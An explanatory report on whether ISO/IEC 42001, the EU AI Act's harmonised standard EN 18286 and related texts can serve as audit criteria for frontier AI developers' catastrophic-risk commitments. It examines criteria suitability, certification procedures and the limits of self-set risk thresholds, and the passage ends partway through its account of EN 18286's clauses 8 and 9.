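# Whether ISO/IEC 42001 and EU harmonised AI standards can serve as audit criteria for frontier AI developers

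## What makes a document usable as audit criteria

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. The harmonised standards for the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, are European standards written at the European Commission's request. If a company meets one that is cited in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary text that model providers can use to show that they comply with the Act. A government, a customer or an insurer might want an auditor to check a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability, against one of these documents, but the result would be useful only if the document can serve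 as audit criteria.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a general guide to auditing, ISO 19011. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), the draft of the current edition, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering evidence and judging how far an organisation fulfils the audit criteria. The criteria are a "set of requirements used as a reference against which objective evidence is compared". An audit finding is the result of that comparison and indicates conformity or nonconformity (auditors often write "compliance" where the requirement comes from law). Without criteria there can be no findings, and Hoyle writes in a handbook entry on auditing that "examinations without such a standard are surveys but not audits".

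Suppose a developer has written that it tests every new model, before release, for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. An auditor can list the models released that year, pick a sample, and check whether each has test records dated before its release. A missing record is a nonconformity. If the developer had written only that it takes biological risk seriously, the auditor could read the same records, interview staff and write an informative report, but could not identify a nonconformity, because the statement doesn't specify what the developer must do.

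Every audit also has a scope, which is the sites, units, activities and period it covers. ISO allows a management system to cover a whole organisation or a single section of it, so an audit of a company may cover only one department. Auditors usually work from samples because time and money are limited. In a first-party audit the organisation checks itself, in a second-party audit a customer or another interested party checks it, and in a third-party audit an independent body does.

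### Certification, assurance and testing

People use the word "audit" loosely for three activities that lead to quite different statements.

One form of audit is the certification of a management system, which is the set of policies, roles and processes through which an organisation sets and pursues objectives. A management system standard sets requirements for how the organisation runs those processes. A certification body audits the organisation and, if satisfied, states in writing that it meets the named standard. The certification body may itself be accredited, meaning that another body has formally recognised it as competent and impartial. For a bakery, such a certificate would show that the bakery has a procedure for dealing with bad loaves, but not that any particular loaf is good.

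Assurance comes from accountancy. An older version of the rules of AICPA, the American accountants' institute, describes it as a practitioner giving an opinion on subject matter, or on an assertion about it, for which someone else is responsible. An assertion might be "we tested every model before release between January and June". How much confidence the opinion provides depends on the type of engagement. In an examination, according to *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*, a guide to the American rules, the practitioner seeks reasonable assurance, which is a high but not absolute level of confidence. A review gives less assurance. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner carries out a list of steps agreed in advance and reports the results without giving an opinion.

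Claims about the future need different handling from claims about the past. In a draft standard on sustainability information, ISO (2024) has the checker verify that historical data are materially correct, but validate that the assumptions and methods behind a statement about a future outcome are reasonable. Developers make safety claims of both kinds. An auditor can verify a developer's claim that it ran a test, but cannot verify its promise to stop if the test shows danger until a test does so.

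Testing a model means running it on chosen tasks and recording what it does. The outcome is a measurement, say a score of 62% on a set of laboratory questions. That number shows neither conformity nor nonconformity until some requirement sets a limit for it. ISO counts tests among the ways of obtaining objective evidence, so a model test can feed into a certification audit or an assurance opinion without being either one. The reverse also holds, and matters more in practice: an auditor can certify a management system without running a model at all. (How deeply an outsider looks is a separate variable again, which the AI Assurance Levels, a proposed scale for audits of frontier developers, try to grade.)

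### Suitable criteria

Accountants have a written test for whether criteria are suitable, set out in *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) usually cited as ISAE 3000 (Revised). Practitioners should take on an engagement only if the criteria are suitable, and otherwise decline it or get better criteria. The test has five parts, which ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, explains roughly as follows.

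| Characteristic | What the criteria must do | Invented requirement that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Lead to conclusions that help the intended readers decide something | "The developer shall state the number of pages in each safety report." |
| Completeness | Leave out no factor that could change the conclusion | "The developer shall test each model before public release", as the only rule on dangerous models, although staff use some models that the public never sees |
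| Reliability | Let similarly qualified practitioners reach reasonably consistent results | "The developer shall apply sufficient safeguards." |
| Neutrality | Lead to conclusions free from bias | "The developer shall report the tests in which its safeguards held." |
| Understandability | Lead to conclusions that readers can follow | "Tier 2 measures shall apply to materially novel deployments", with neither term defined |

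Relevance and reliability can conflict. The page-count rule is perfectly reliable, since any two auditors would get the same count, but it is useless. A requirement for "sufficient safeguards" is highly relevant, but two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether a company had met it. A drafter who wants reliability is tempted to require things that are easy to count.

Whether a document is complete enough to serve as audit criteria depends partly on the conclusion the auditor has to reach. A rule requiring tests for biological weapons may be complete enough for an opinion on whether a company runs such tests, but it is badly incomplete for an opinion on whether the company manages catastrophic risk, because it leaves out cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Calling a document suitable therefore makes little sense without specifying the conclusion.

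The American counterpart is section 105 of the attestation standards (AT-C 105). It is based on ISAE 3000, the Journal of Accountancy reported when the American standards came out in their present form. The section lists four characteristics of suitable criteria: relevance, objectivity, measurability and completeness. Objectivity corresponds to neutrality and measurability to reliability, while understandability is not listed separately. The American board has since proposed revisions to the section, according to the Journal of Accountancy, but the two lists are similar enough to use the five-part one for both.

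### Drafting requirements that others can assess

The accountants' test applies to criteria that already exist. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), numbered ISO/IEC 17007, is a guide for people who are still writing them. ISO and the IEC, its sister body for electrical standards, published it in February 2026. It covers standards, technical specifications, codes of practice and regulations, which are all the kinds of document at issue for frontier AI. Conformity assessment means demonstrating that something fulfils stated requirements, and it includes auditing, testing, inspection and certification.

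The guide rests on five principles: separating types of provision, neutrality towards the parties who do the assessing, a functional approach, comparable results, and good practice. Separation has the most direct consequences for drafting. Three types of provision need to stay apart:

- requirements for the thing under assessment
- methods for a single activity, such as a test
- rules for the assessment as a whole, including who carries it out and what statement follows

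In the earlier example of the biological weapons test, the requirement is that every model takes the test before release. The method covers the choice of questions, the number of attempts and the tools the model may use. The rules cover whether the company checks itself or hires an outsider, how often checks take place, and whether they lead to a certificate.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), the draft behind the published guide, gives reasons for keeping requirements separate from the rules for assessing them. Different users of one requirement may want different ways of demonstrating that it is met, and a regulator can more easily refer to the part it needs. The requirement binds the company, while the rules of assessment bind the assessor, so a text that mixes them leaves it unclear who is responsible for what. The draft does allow a test method to share a document with the requirement,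 in its own section, where this is necessary for repeatable and reproducible results. That exception looks important for AI because the same model can score very differently depending on how it is prompted and how many tries it gets, so a limit on a test score means little unless the test method is also fixed.

ISO/IEC uses "neutrality" in a different sense from accountants. It wants requirements written so that the company itself, a customer or an independent body could each assess them. The functional approach divides the assessment into steps. Somebody selects what to examine (which models, which months), determines the facts, reviews whether the selection and fact-finding were adequate, decides, and then issues a statement. A test report belongs to the second step, so a developer that publishes one has not yet shown that anybody reviewed whether the test was suitable.

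A normative document should also make clear what its requirements apply to. For AI, they could apply to a company, a model or a product built on the model, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

### Three distinctions

In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. ISO/IEC (2021) makes the same distinction between types of management system standard. Type A standards provide requirements and Type B standards provide guidelines, and only Type A can support a certificate. ISO 19011, for example, is guidance. When a company has ignored a "should", the auditor may note an opportunity for improvement but cannot record a nonconformity. Companies' own policies are harder to interpret because they use "we will", "we expect to" and "we aim to", sometimes in one paragraph, and an auditor has to work out which of these is a commitment. ISO does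 count expectations that are "generally implied" by custom as requirements, but this helps little in a field where the customs are only a few years old.

The distinction between process and result is the most likely to mislead an outside reader. A standard can require a process, as in "The developer shall have a procedure for assessing dangerous capabilities", or a result, as in "No released model shall give a novice substantial help in making a pathogen". A company with a fine procedure can meet the first requirement and still release a model that breaks the second. Requirements to perform an act, such as running a given test before release, fall between the two. An auditor can check from records that the company performed the act, but this does not guarantee that the model is safe.

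Standards bodies have traditionally preferred to specify results rather than processes. In guidance that preceded ISO/IEC 17007, ISO/IEC (1994) advised drafters to specify performance, together with limiting values, tolerances and test methods, and to specify manufacturing processes only when they could not adequately specify the product otherwise. That exception arguably applies to frontier AI. Engineers can state the load at which a beam must not break, but there is no agreed score below which a model is safe from loss of control. Process requirements may therefore be the best available option, but they support a weaker conclusion than performance requirements would, because a certificate for a developer's process is not a finding about its model.

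The remaining distinction is who wrote the criteria. Audit practice allows a company to supply its own. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the published edition of ISO 19011, includes policies and requirements specified by the organisation itself among the possible criteria. Assurance practice is stricter. As Ciferi's *What are criteria (in assurance)?*, a practitioners' explainer, summarises the rule, only established criteria, such as those in law or from a recognised standards body, are presumed suitable. The practitioner has to test a company's own criteria against all five characteristics.

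This caution is needed because a company that writes its own criteria can write easy ones, or loosen them shortly before an audit. But self-set criteria can also be much more specific than an outside committee's, since the developer knows its models best. Many arrangements combine the two. For example, an outside standard may require a company to set its own risk limits and keep to them. The auditor then works from an outside document, but the company decides how strict the limits are.

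### What frontier developers promise

The criteria that frontier developers have set for themselves are mostly in their safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks, laying down which capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards and decisions. Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. A catastrophic-risk commitment is a promise in such a document about risks of mass harm, for example from biological weapons or from loss of control over AI. The commitments fall into eight kinds:

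1. Capability thresholds: levels of dangerous ability at which stricter rules begin.
2. Scheduled evaluations: tests for those abilities at fixed points, such as before release, every few months, or after a set increase in the computing power used for training.
3. Safeguards before release: protections that a model past a threshold needs before outsiders can use it, such as filters on its answers and monitoring for misuse.
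4. Protection of model weights: security for the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model with the safeguards removed.
5. Conditions for stopping: circumstances in which the developer will halt training or withhold a model.
6. Rules for internal use: limits on what staff, and the company's own automated systems, may do with a model before or without its release.
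7. Governance and exceptions: who decides, who can object, and how the company may change the framework or depart from it.
8. Outside review with incident reporting: access for independent evaluators, and notice to authorities or the public when something goes wrong.

Some commitments in a developer's safety framework are much easier to audit than others. An auditor can check the dates in an evaluation schedule against the company's records. The auditor can also confirm that a capability threshold exists and that the company applied it, but whether a model has crossed it depends on a test method that the framework may not specify. Conditions for stopping are probably the hardest to audit. If the condition has never arisen, there is no past conduct to sample, so the auditor can only judge whether the company's arrangements would work: who would see the test result, how fast, and whether that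 person has the authority to stop a training run.

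## The text of ISO/IEC 42001 and the rules for certifying against it

An auditor who wants an external document to check such promises against would probably start with ISO/IEC 42001, because it contains requirements, not just guidance, and certification bodies already have rules for auditing against it. The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), came out in December 2023 and applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services built on AI.

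Other standards bodies have since adopted it unchanged. The Indian edition is the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), and CEN, one of the European standards organisations, approved ISO/IEC's text without modification in March 2026. CEN's approval made it a European standard but did not by itself create a presumption of conformity. (EN 18286, the quality management standard written for the AI Act, is a separate document.)

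The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10. These follow the same order as the clauses of ISO's standards on quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001) and share some of their wording, so a company already certified to either standard will find much of the text familiar. Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk, such as a review board or a filter on a model's answers. Annex B gives guidance on each control, Annex C lists possible objectives and sources of risk, and Annex D covers use in different sectors.

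### Clauses 4 to 10

Clause 4, on context, requires the organisation to identify the external and internal issues that affect its AI work, its role (developer, provider, user or several of these), its interested parties, and which of their requirements it will address through the management system. The organisation must then set the management system's boundary and document it.

Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy, provide resources and assign responsibilities. The policy must suit the organisation's purpose, provide a framework for setting objectives, and include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the AI management system. If that system covers only part of a company, "top management" means the people who run that part, so the chief executive of a frontier developer could fall outside the term.

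Most of what matters for severe risks is in clause 6. Under 6.1.1, the organisation must have risk criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. Under 6.1.2, it must have a process for assessing risks, designed so that repeated assessments can give consistent, valid and comparable results. Suppose a developer has set itself the objective that nobody should use its models to make a biological weapon. The process would then run roughly like this:

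1. Identify risks that help or hinder the objective, for example that a new model gives novices useful laboratory advice.
2. Analyse each one: the consequences for the company, for individuals and for societies, the realistic likelihood where applicable, and the resulting level of risk.
3. Compare that level with the risk criteria, and rank the risks for treatment.

In risk treatment (6.1.3), the developer decides what to do about the risks. It picks an option, such as releasing the model with safeguards, and determines which controls that option requires. It compares these controls with those in Annex A to check that it has not overlooked any, and adds its own where Annex A falls short. It records the outcome in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies what it has included and excluded. Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept whatever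 risk remains.

Clause 6.1.4 adds an impact assessment. The organisation must determine how an AI system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, document the result, and consider it in the risk assessment. This may be the standard's most useful requirement for frontier AI. A developer that has published a safety framework on biological weapons can hardly claim that it did not foresee such misuse, so an auditor could reasonably ask why an impact assessment omits it. But the clause only requires the developer to assess and consider impacts, and does not specify a level of impact at which it must not release the model.

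The rest of clause 6 covers objectives, which must be measurable "if practicable", and requires the organisation to plan any changes it makes to the system. Clause 7 covers resources, competence, awareness, communication and document control, including version control.

Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out its plans, implement its chosen controls, monitor whether they work, and repeat its risk assessments at planned intervals or when significant changes are proposed or occur. Clause 9 requires it to monitor its own performance, run internal audits and hold management reviews. The internal audits have to check the system against both the standard and the organisation's own requirements. When something fails, clause 10 requires the organisation to correct it, look for the cause, check whether similar failures exist elsewhere, and keep evidence of what it did.

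### Annex A and the statement of applicability

The 38 controls fall into nine groups.

| Group | Controls | Example of what the organisation must do |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Document a policy for developing or using AI |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Document the data and computing resources a system uses |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess possible effects on society throughout a system's life |
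| System life cycle | 9 | Define measures for verifying and validating a system, with criteria for using them |
| Data | 5 | Define a process for recording where data came from |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Ensure that people use a system as intended |
| Third parties and customers | 3 | Allocate responsibilities among suppliers, partners and customers |

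Nearly all of these require a process, a plan or a record. Two come closer to requiring a result. The organisation must ensure that its data meet its data quality requirements and that a system meets "appropriate requirements" before deployment, but it writes both sets of requirements itself.

An organisation can exclude a control if it justifies the exclusion in the statement of applicability, for example because the risk assessment shows no need for the control or no outside rule requires it. A hospital that buys a finished diagnostic system could exclude the control on managing development data because it develops nothing. Frontier developers do nearly everything the annex covers, so they would find most exclusions hard to defend. Excluding a control also does not remove a duty that appears in the clauses. If a developer excluded the control on societal impacts, clause 6.1.4 would still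 require it to assess consequences for societies.

Annex B contains the passages that most resemble a safety framework. Its guidance covers release criteria, sign-offs at each stage of development, acceptable error rates, and a process for handling exceptions to policy. It also recommends that staff be able to report concerns anonymously and with protection from reprisals, and it lists model stealing as a security threat. The annex is labelled "normative", which could mislead a reader, because its text uses "should" and "can". An organisation must consider the guidance when it implements controls, but it may replace the guidance with its own method without justifying the change. If a developer had no written release criteria, an auditor therefore could not record a nonconformity against Annex B. The auditor would have to rely on the control about requirements before deployment and argue that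 the developer had none.

### Choices the standard leaves to the organisation

Three of these choices largely determine what a certificate is worth. The first is the boundary of the management system. A developer could certify the system for its business products and leave out research, where staff train models and use them before release. ISO/IEC 42001 by itself does little to prevent this. The rules for certification bodies are stricter, requiring them to ensure that the scope includes "all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system" and that the developer has dealt with its interfaces to activities outside the scope. If the AI system in scope is a chatbot, training its underlying model looks like a significant process. It is much less clear whether an unreleased model that only staff use is relevant to the chatbot.

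ISO/IEC 42001 requires risk criteria that distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks, but does not set the threshold between them. NIST, the US standards institute, hosts a crosswalk that matches its own AI Risk Management Framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The framework's item on determining and documenting the organisation's risk tolerance corresponds to clause 6.1.1, so both texts leave the tolerance to the organisation. The framework also has an item on determining whether development or deployment should proceed, and every counterpart the crosswalk lists for it is in Annex B, not in clauses 4 to 10.

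The organisation also chooses its objectives, and this affects its other choices because clause 6.1.2 ties risks to objectives. A developer whose objectives are accuracy, uptime and customer trust would look for risks to those. The impact assessment partly corrects for this, since it has to cover foreseeable misuse whatever the objectives are. Annex C lists eleven possible objectives, including fairness, privacy, safety and security, and seven sources of risk, including the level of automation, hardware faults and immature technology. Both lists are optional, and neither mentions weapons or loss of control over AI.

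The organisation also makes smaller choices, including how often to assess risks and which documents interested parties may see. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, an explainer from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the organisation also determines what to monitor and measure.

Two developers with equally capable models could hold the same certificate while accepting different levels of risk, as long as each has documented its criteria, applied them consistently and followed its own procedures. For example, one might treat any substantial help to a novice bioweapon maker as unacceptable and withhold a model that gives it, while the other might accept the same risk if a vice-president signs a form.

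This freedom exists because the same text has to work for a bank, a hospital and a company that trains frontier models, and no single limit on risk would suit all three. A standard common to such organisations can prescribe little more than method, and ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to further guidance on that, such as ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management. The drawback is that the standard's strictness varies with the company that adopts it.

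### The certification audit

Certification bodies must follow two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 (2015) covers all kinds of management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), adds requirements specific to AI. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces clauses of both in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for certification bodies seeking accreditation.

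The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors study the developer's documents to understand how it designed its management system, how it assesses risk and whether it is ready for stage 2, and they write a report. In stage 2 they examine whether the management system works in practice and whether the developer follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. They interview staff, observe processes and read records, usually from a sample. The rules permit other methods but do not require the auditors to run a model.

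For each nonconformity, auditors must cite a specific requirement and the evidence that the developer failed to meet it. They may point out opportunities for improvement, but they must not record a nonconformity as an opportunity for improvement, or suggest what caused a nonconformity or how to fix it. The developer agrees the audit dates in advance and may object to particular members of the audit team. At the closing meeting, the auditors must tell the developer that their evidence came from a sample and therefore carries some uncertainty.

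A successful audit begins a three-year cycle. Surveillance audits take place in the first and second years, the first within twelve months of the certification decision, and a recertification audit follows in the third year, before the certificate expires. Between audits, the developer must by contract report without delay anything that may affect its management system's ability to meet the standard, including changes in ownership, key staff or the system itself. A developer can release several models between two audits, and the auditors may see the decisions about them only afterwards.

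ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum qualifications for auditors. Each auditor needs education equivalent to university level, four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training in such audits. Each must also have audited management systems for at least ten days, or in at least three audits, within the past five years. A team leader needs experience supervised by someone who has conducted at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Audits against the information security standard can substitute during a transition period that can run to the end of 2027.

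None of this makes an auditor competent to judge a test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. The certification body must set further criteria for the client's technical area, and the audit team must know the risks of the client's business sector. A careful certification body could conclude that auditing a frontier developer calls for a biosecurity specialist. The rules would let it bring one in as a technical expert to advise the auditors, but they do not require it to.

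Audit time depends mainly on headcount. ISO/IEC's final draft of the 2025 document starts from the number of people involved in AI life cycle processes and then applies adjustment factors. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, an audit firm's explainer, gives 6.5 auditor days for an organisation with up to ten such people and several AI roles, and 17.5 days for one with 126 to 175. Three auditors would use 17.5 days in about six working days. Even if they only examined the 38 controls, they would have less than half an auditor day for each. A frontier developer has more people than either organisation and would get more days, but the number of days grows more slowly than headcount. In the table, a workforce about seventeen times as large gets less than three times as many days.

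Under the independence rules, a certification body may not carry out its clients' internal audits, outsource the certification work, or advise its clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It must also have insurance or an equivalent arrangement, with cover proportionate to the client's turnover.

Before the audit, the developer tells the certification body which information it cannot show because it is confidential or sensitive. This might include source code or records of how well a control works. The certification body then decides whether it can audit the system adequately without that information. If it can't, the audit does not go ahead until the developer grants access. This safeguard depends on the certification body being willing to turn away a client.

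The certificate names the organisation, the sites, the standard, the scope, the dates and the version of the statement of applicability. It must also state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. The developer may not use it to suggest that a model is certified or that the certificate covers activities outside its scope. The detailed findings are in the audit report, which goes to the developer and is otherwise confidential.

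### The five characteristics applied

The accountants' test shows where the text is strong and weak, although it is not part of the certification rules. An assurance practitioner would begin by presuming that ISO/IEC 42001 is suitable, because ISO and IEC are recognised standards bodies. That presumption seems reasonable if the conclusion is "this developer runs an orderly management system for AI". It is harder to justify for the conclusion a government or an insurer is likely to want, which is that the developer keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable limits.

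**Relevance.** A company without a risk assessment, clear responsibilities or a way to correct failures is unlikely to handle catastrophic risks well, so a government would learn something important if a developer failed an audit against ISO/IEC 42001. It would learn less from a pass, because both developers in the earlier example would pass.

**Completeness.** For the first conclusion, the standard covers the whole cycle from planning to correction, and it is hard to name a large omission. For the second, it omits most of what could change the answer. It contains no capability threshold, no evaluation that every developer must run, no security level for model weights and no condition for stopping. Climate change is the only worldwide hazard named in clauses 4 to 10, and every organisation must consider whether it is relevant. A developer can fill these gaps itself, but the completeness then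 comes from its own documents rather than the standard.

Reliability varies from clause to clause. Two auditors would nearly always agree on whether an internal audit took place or whether managers approved the treatment plan. They could easily disagree on whether corrective action was "appropriate" or whether a change was "significant" enough to require a new risk assessment. The competence rules in ISO/IEC 42006 should reduce such disagreements somewhat.

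Reading the texts can't show how much they do so in practice. The texts establish what an auditor is entitled to examine and which failures count as nonconformities, but not how hard auditors press a developer on its risk criteria, how often auditors find serious faults, or whether two teams would reach the same result at the same company. Finding out would take audit reports, which are confidential by default, or an experiment in which two teams audit one developer separately.

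The wording of ISO/IEC 42001 is neutral, but it lets the developer set its own risk criteria. Unlike an assurance practitioner, a certification auditor is not instructed to test those criteria for bias. However, ISO/IEC 42006 requires the audit to determine that the developer has identified the necessary controls, which gives the auditor some room to challenge the developer.

**Understandability.** Auditors will have little trouble understanding the standard, since it defines its main terms. Outside readers will have more trouble, because the certificate gives the version number of the statement of applicability but not its contents. A customer therefore cannot tell which controls the developer excluded or what level of risk it accepted. The rules against misleading statements apply only to the developer's claims, and many readers will still take "certified for AI" to mean that the AI is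 safe.

On this reading, ISO/IEC 42001 supplies suitable criteria for an opinion on how a developer manages its AI work, but an opinion on catastrophic risk would need additional criteria.

### A safety framework inside the certified system

A serious argument for ISO/IEC 42001 is that frontier developers' safety frameworks could fill its gaps. The gaps are all places where the organisation supplies the content, and frontier developers have already written that content in their frameworks. A developer could make its framework part of the certified system, and the auditors would then have to check whether the developer follows it.

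Clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation add its own controls, and clause 8.1 requires it to implement the controls it has chosen. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the audit criteria include the client's own defined processes and documentation as well as ISO/IEC 42001. In stage 2 of the audit, auditors must confirm that the client follows its own policies. ISO/IEC 42006 also allows auditors to extend the criteria to controls beyond Annex A.

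If a developer released a model without the biological weapons test that a framework inside its management system required, the auditors would record a nonconformity and the developer would have to correct it. This would not require a new law. Certification offers considerably more than a published promise because the auditors come back every year, can read internal records under a confidentiality agreement, and work to established rules on independence.

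All eight kinds of catastrophic-risk commitment could fit into the system. The table shows one plausible way to do this and what the auditors would largely have to accept as given.

| Commitment | Place in the system | What the auditors accept as given |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Risk criteria (6.1.1) | The level of each threshold |
| Scheduled evaluations | Repeated risk assessments (8.2) and verification measures (A.6.2.4) | The interval and, mostly, the choice of test |
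| Safeguards before release | Added controls and requirements before deployment (A.6.2.5) | How much misuse the safeguards may let through |
| Protection of model weights | Added controls, or a linked information security system | Which attackers the security must withstand |
| Conditions for stopping | Risk criteria and requirements before deployment | What counts as reason to stop |
| Rules for internal use | Processes for responsible use (A.9.2) | Which internal uses need approval |
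| Governance and exceptions | Roles (5.3) and AI policy (5.2) | Who may grant an exception, and on what grounds |
| Outside review and incident reporting | Communication (7.4) and the incident plan (A.8.4) | Which outsiders get access, and what counts as an incident |

The right-hand column contains most of what people dispute about safety frameworks. If a developer had set a threshold through its own process and the responsible managers had accepted the remaining risk, an auditor who thought the threshold far too high would have no clause to cite against it.

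Auditors do have some power over substance. Clause 6.1.2 requires a process designed to give valid results, and clause 9.1 requires the developer to choose measurement methods that ensure valid results, as applicable. An auditor could cite those clauses if a developer tested for dangerous knowledge with ten easy questions, or tested a model version that differed greatly from the one it released. The audit must also determine whether the management system is effective. This is probably the standard's best safeguard against an empty framework, but it requires an auditor who can recognise a bad test, and a year of AI experience may not be enough for that.

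The wording of a company's commitments also limits what auditors can check. A commitment worded as "we aim to" does not become a requirement when the company brings it into its management system. If a company states in its framework that it expects to commission outside testing where practical, auditors can ask whether anyone considered it, but not much more.

Nothing requires the developer to include its framework in the certified system. Clause 5.2 requires the AI policy to refer to other company policies "as relevant", and a developer could treat its framework as a public statement separate from that system. The certification body could object that the framework deals with significant risks and therefore belongs within the scope. If it didn't object, an outsider couldn't tell from the certificate that the framework had been left out. A customer or regulator relying on this arrangement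 should ask for the statement of applicability and check that it includes the framework.

Suppose the framework is inside the management system, and its first version bars the release of any model past a biological threshold until outside testers have tried to break the model's safeguards. The developer releases such a model in March without the outside tests, deletes the rule in April, and is audited in June. Clause 7.5 requires control over changes to documents, so the auditors can establish which version applied in March and record a nonconformity. If the developer had deleted the rule in February, the March release would have conformed to the version in force, and the auditors would have had no nonconformity to record against it.

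Several requirements would slow the February change without preventing it. The developer has to plan the change, reassess the risks if the change is significant, get its managers to accept the higher remaining risk, and tell the certification body if the change to the system is major. An auditor might also cite the duty of continual improvement in clause 10.1, but the standard defines improvement as enhancing performance, which the developer measures against objectives it sets itself. A developer that lowered its objectives along with its safeguards could therefore argue that the system still performs well.

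If a law or a contract required the outside tests, the developer could not remove the requirement by editing its own document, and its AI policy would already commit it to meeting applicable requirements. This protection would be partial, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 notes that a certification audit is not a legal compliance audit. A customer, an insurer or a government could instead accept a certificate only if the audit used a named version of the framework, and require notice before any change to it. ISO/IEC 42006 would allow this, because it lets certification require documents other than ISO/IEC 42001. Whoever relied on the certificate would have to insist on these terms, and would first have to judge whether the named version was strict enough.

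## The text and legal effect of EN 18286

A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 writes many of the rules that auditors check it against, so it can loosen them. EN 18286, the European quality management standard for the AI Act, leaves less room for this because it measures a company against the Act's requirements. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Official Journal published the Commission's decision citing it. Those AI Act requirements are for high-risk AI systems, however, and a company can train a frontier model without providing such a system.

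### What the presumption of conformity does

Since 1985, much EU product law has set only "essential requirements", which state the results a product must achieve or the hazards its maker must deal with. Standards supply the technical detail. According to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission asks one or more of the three recognised European standards bodies to write a standard, then reviews the text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. The Commission made its first request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC while the AI Act was still a proposal.

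Under Article 40 of the AI Act, that citation gives high-risk AI systems that conform to the standard a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *OJEU CITATION EC CHECKLIST*, a guide to its review of draft standards, limits the presumption to the legal requirements that the standard "actually" covers. Article 40 also allows for harmonised standards on general-purpose AI models, but none exists.

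Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and its quality management system conforms to EN 18286. If a national authority asks whether the company has adequate procedures for testing the software, it must presume that the company does unless it has evidence otherwise. That presumption doesn't extend to whether the training data represented the applicants fairly, because that is a requirement of Article 10 and EN 18286 covers Article 17. The company would have to show that it meets Article 10 some other way.

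An authority can rebut the presumption, which lasts only as long as the Official Journal lists the standard. Companies may also demonstrate compliance without following the standard.

The presumption also differs from a certificate because it follows from conformity itself, so a provider can claim it without being examined or certified by a third party. If a certified provider turns out to have skipped a clause, it loses the presumption for whatever that clause covers, although it may keep its certificate. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the draft standard, explains that providers of most high-risk systems verify their own quality management systems. A notified body, which is an outside body designated by a government, assesses some biometric systems. Even for those, Article 43 of the Act lets a provider choose self-assessment if it has applied harmonised standards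 for the essential requirements, so a full set of standards could reduce outside checking.

The presumption has little effect for now because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

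### The requirements in clauses 4 to 10

The description of EN 18286 below is based on CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that the two bodies circulated for comment that October, and uses its subclause numbers. The published edition has the same seven main clauses but differs in some wording and numbering.

In ISO 9001, the general quality standard, quality includes meeting customers' expectations. EN 18286 instead defines it as the "set of characteristics of an object that fulfils regulatory requirements", including requirements that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Under this definition, a hiring tool that pleases its customers but discriminates unlawfully would be a poor-quality product. The draft also limits the word "requirement" to needs that are stated and obligatory, dropping the "generally implied" expectations that ISO includes. This helps auditors because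 they don't have to guess what customary practice requires.

Clauses 4 to 7 and clause 10 concern the organisation. Under clause 4, the provider must identify the legal requirements that apply to its AI systems, list the systems that its quality management system covers, and write a compliance strategy. For each essential requirement, it chooses a means of compliance: a cited harmonised standard, a "common specification" (a technical text that the Commission adopts itself), another standard, or its own solution. For either of the last two, it must justify the choice and produce objective evidence that the system meets the requirement. Its documentation must be "written for an audience of auditors" and available to authorities.

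Clause 5 requires a quality policy, clear responsibilities and a specific role that oversees the risk management system and the approval of risk controls. Clause 6 requires verifiable quality objectives and a plan for risks to the functioning of the management system, such as a lack of staff with the right expertise. Risks from the AI system itself come under clause 8. Clause 7 covers resources, competence and communication, including a duty to inform authorities and business customers, as applicable, when something fails to conform.

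Clauses 8 and 9 apply to each AI system, and they go well beyond ISO/IEC 42001. The main steps run as follows:

1. The provider states the system's intended purpose and sets up a risk management system that aims at a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.
2. It translates the legal requirements into requirements for the system, which must be complete, unambiguous, verifiable and free of conflicts with one another.
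3. It writes test plans with "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results, and fixes the test conditions so that others can reproduce them.
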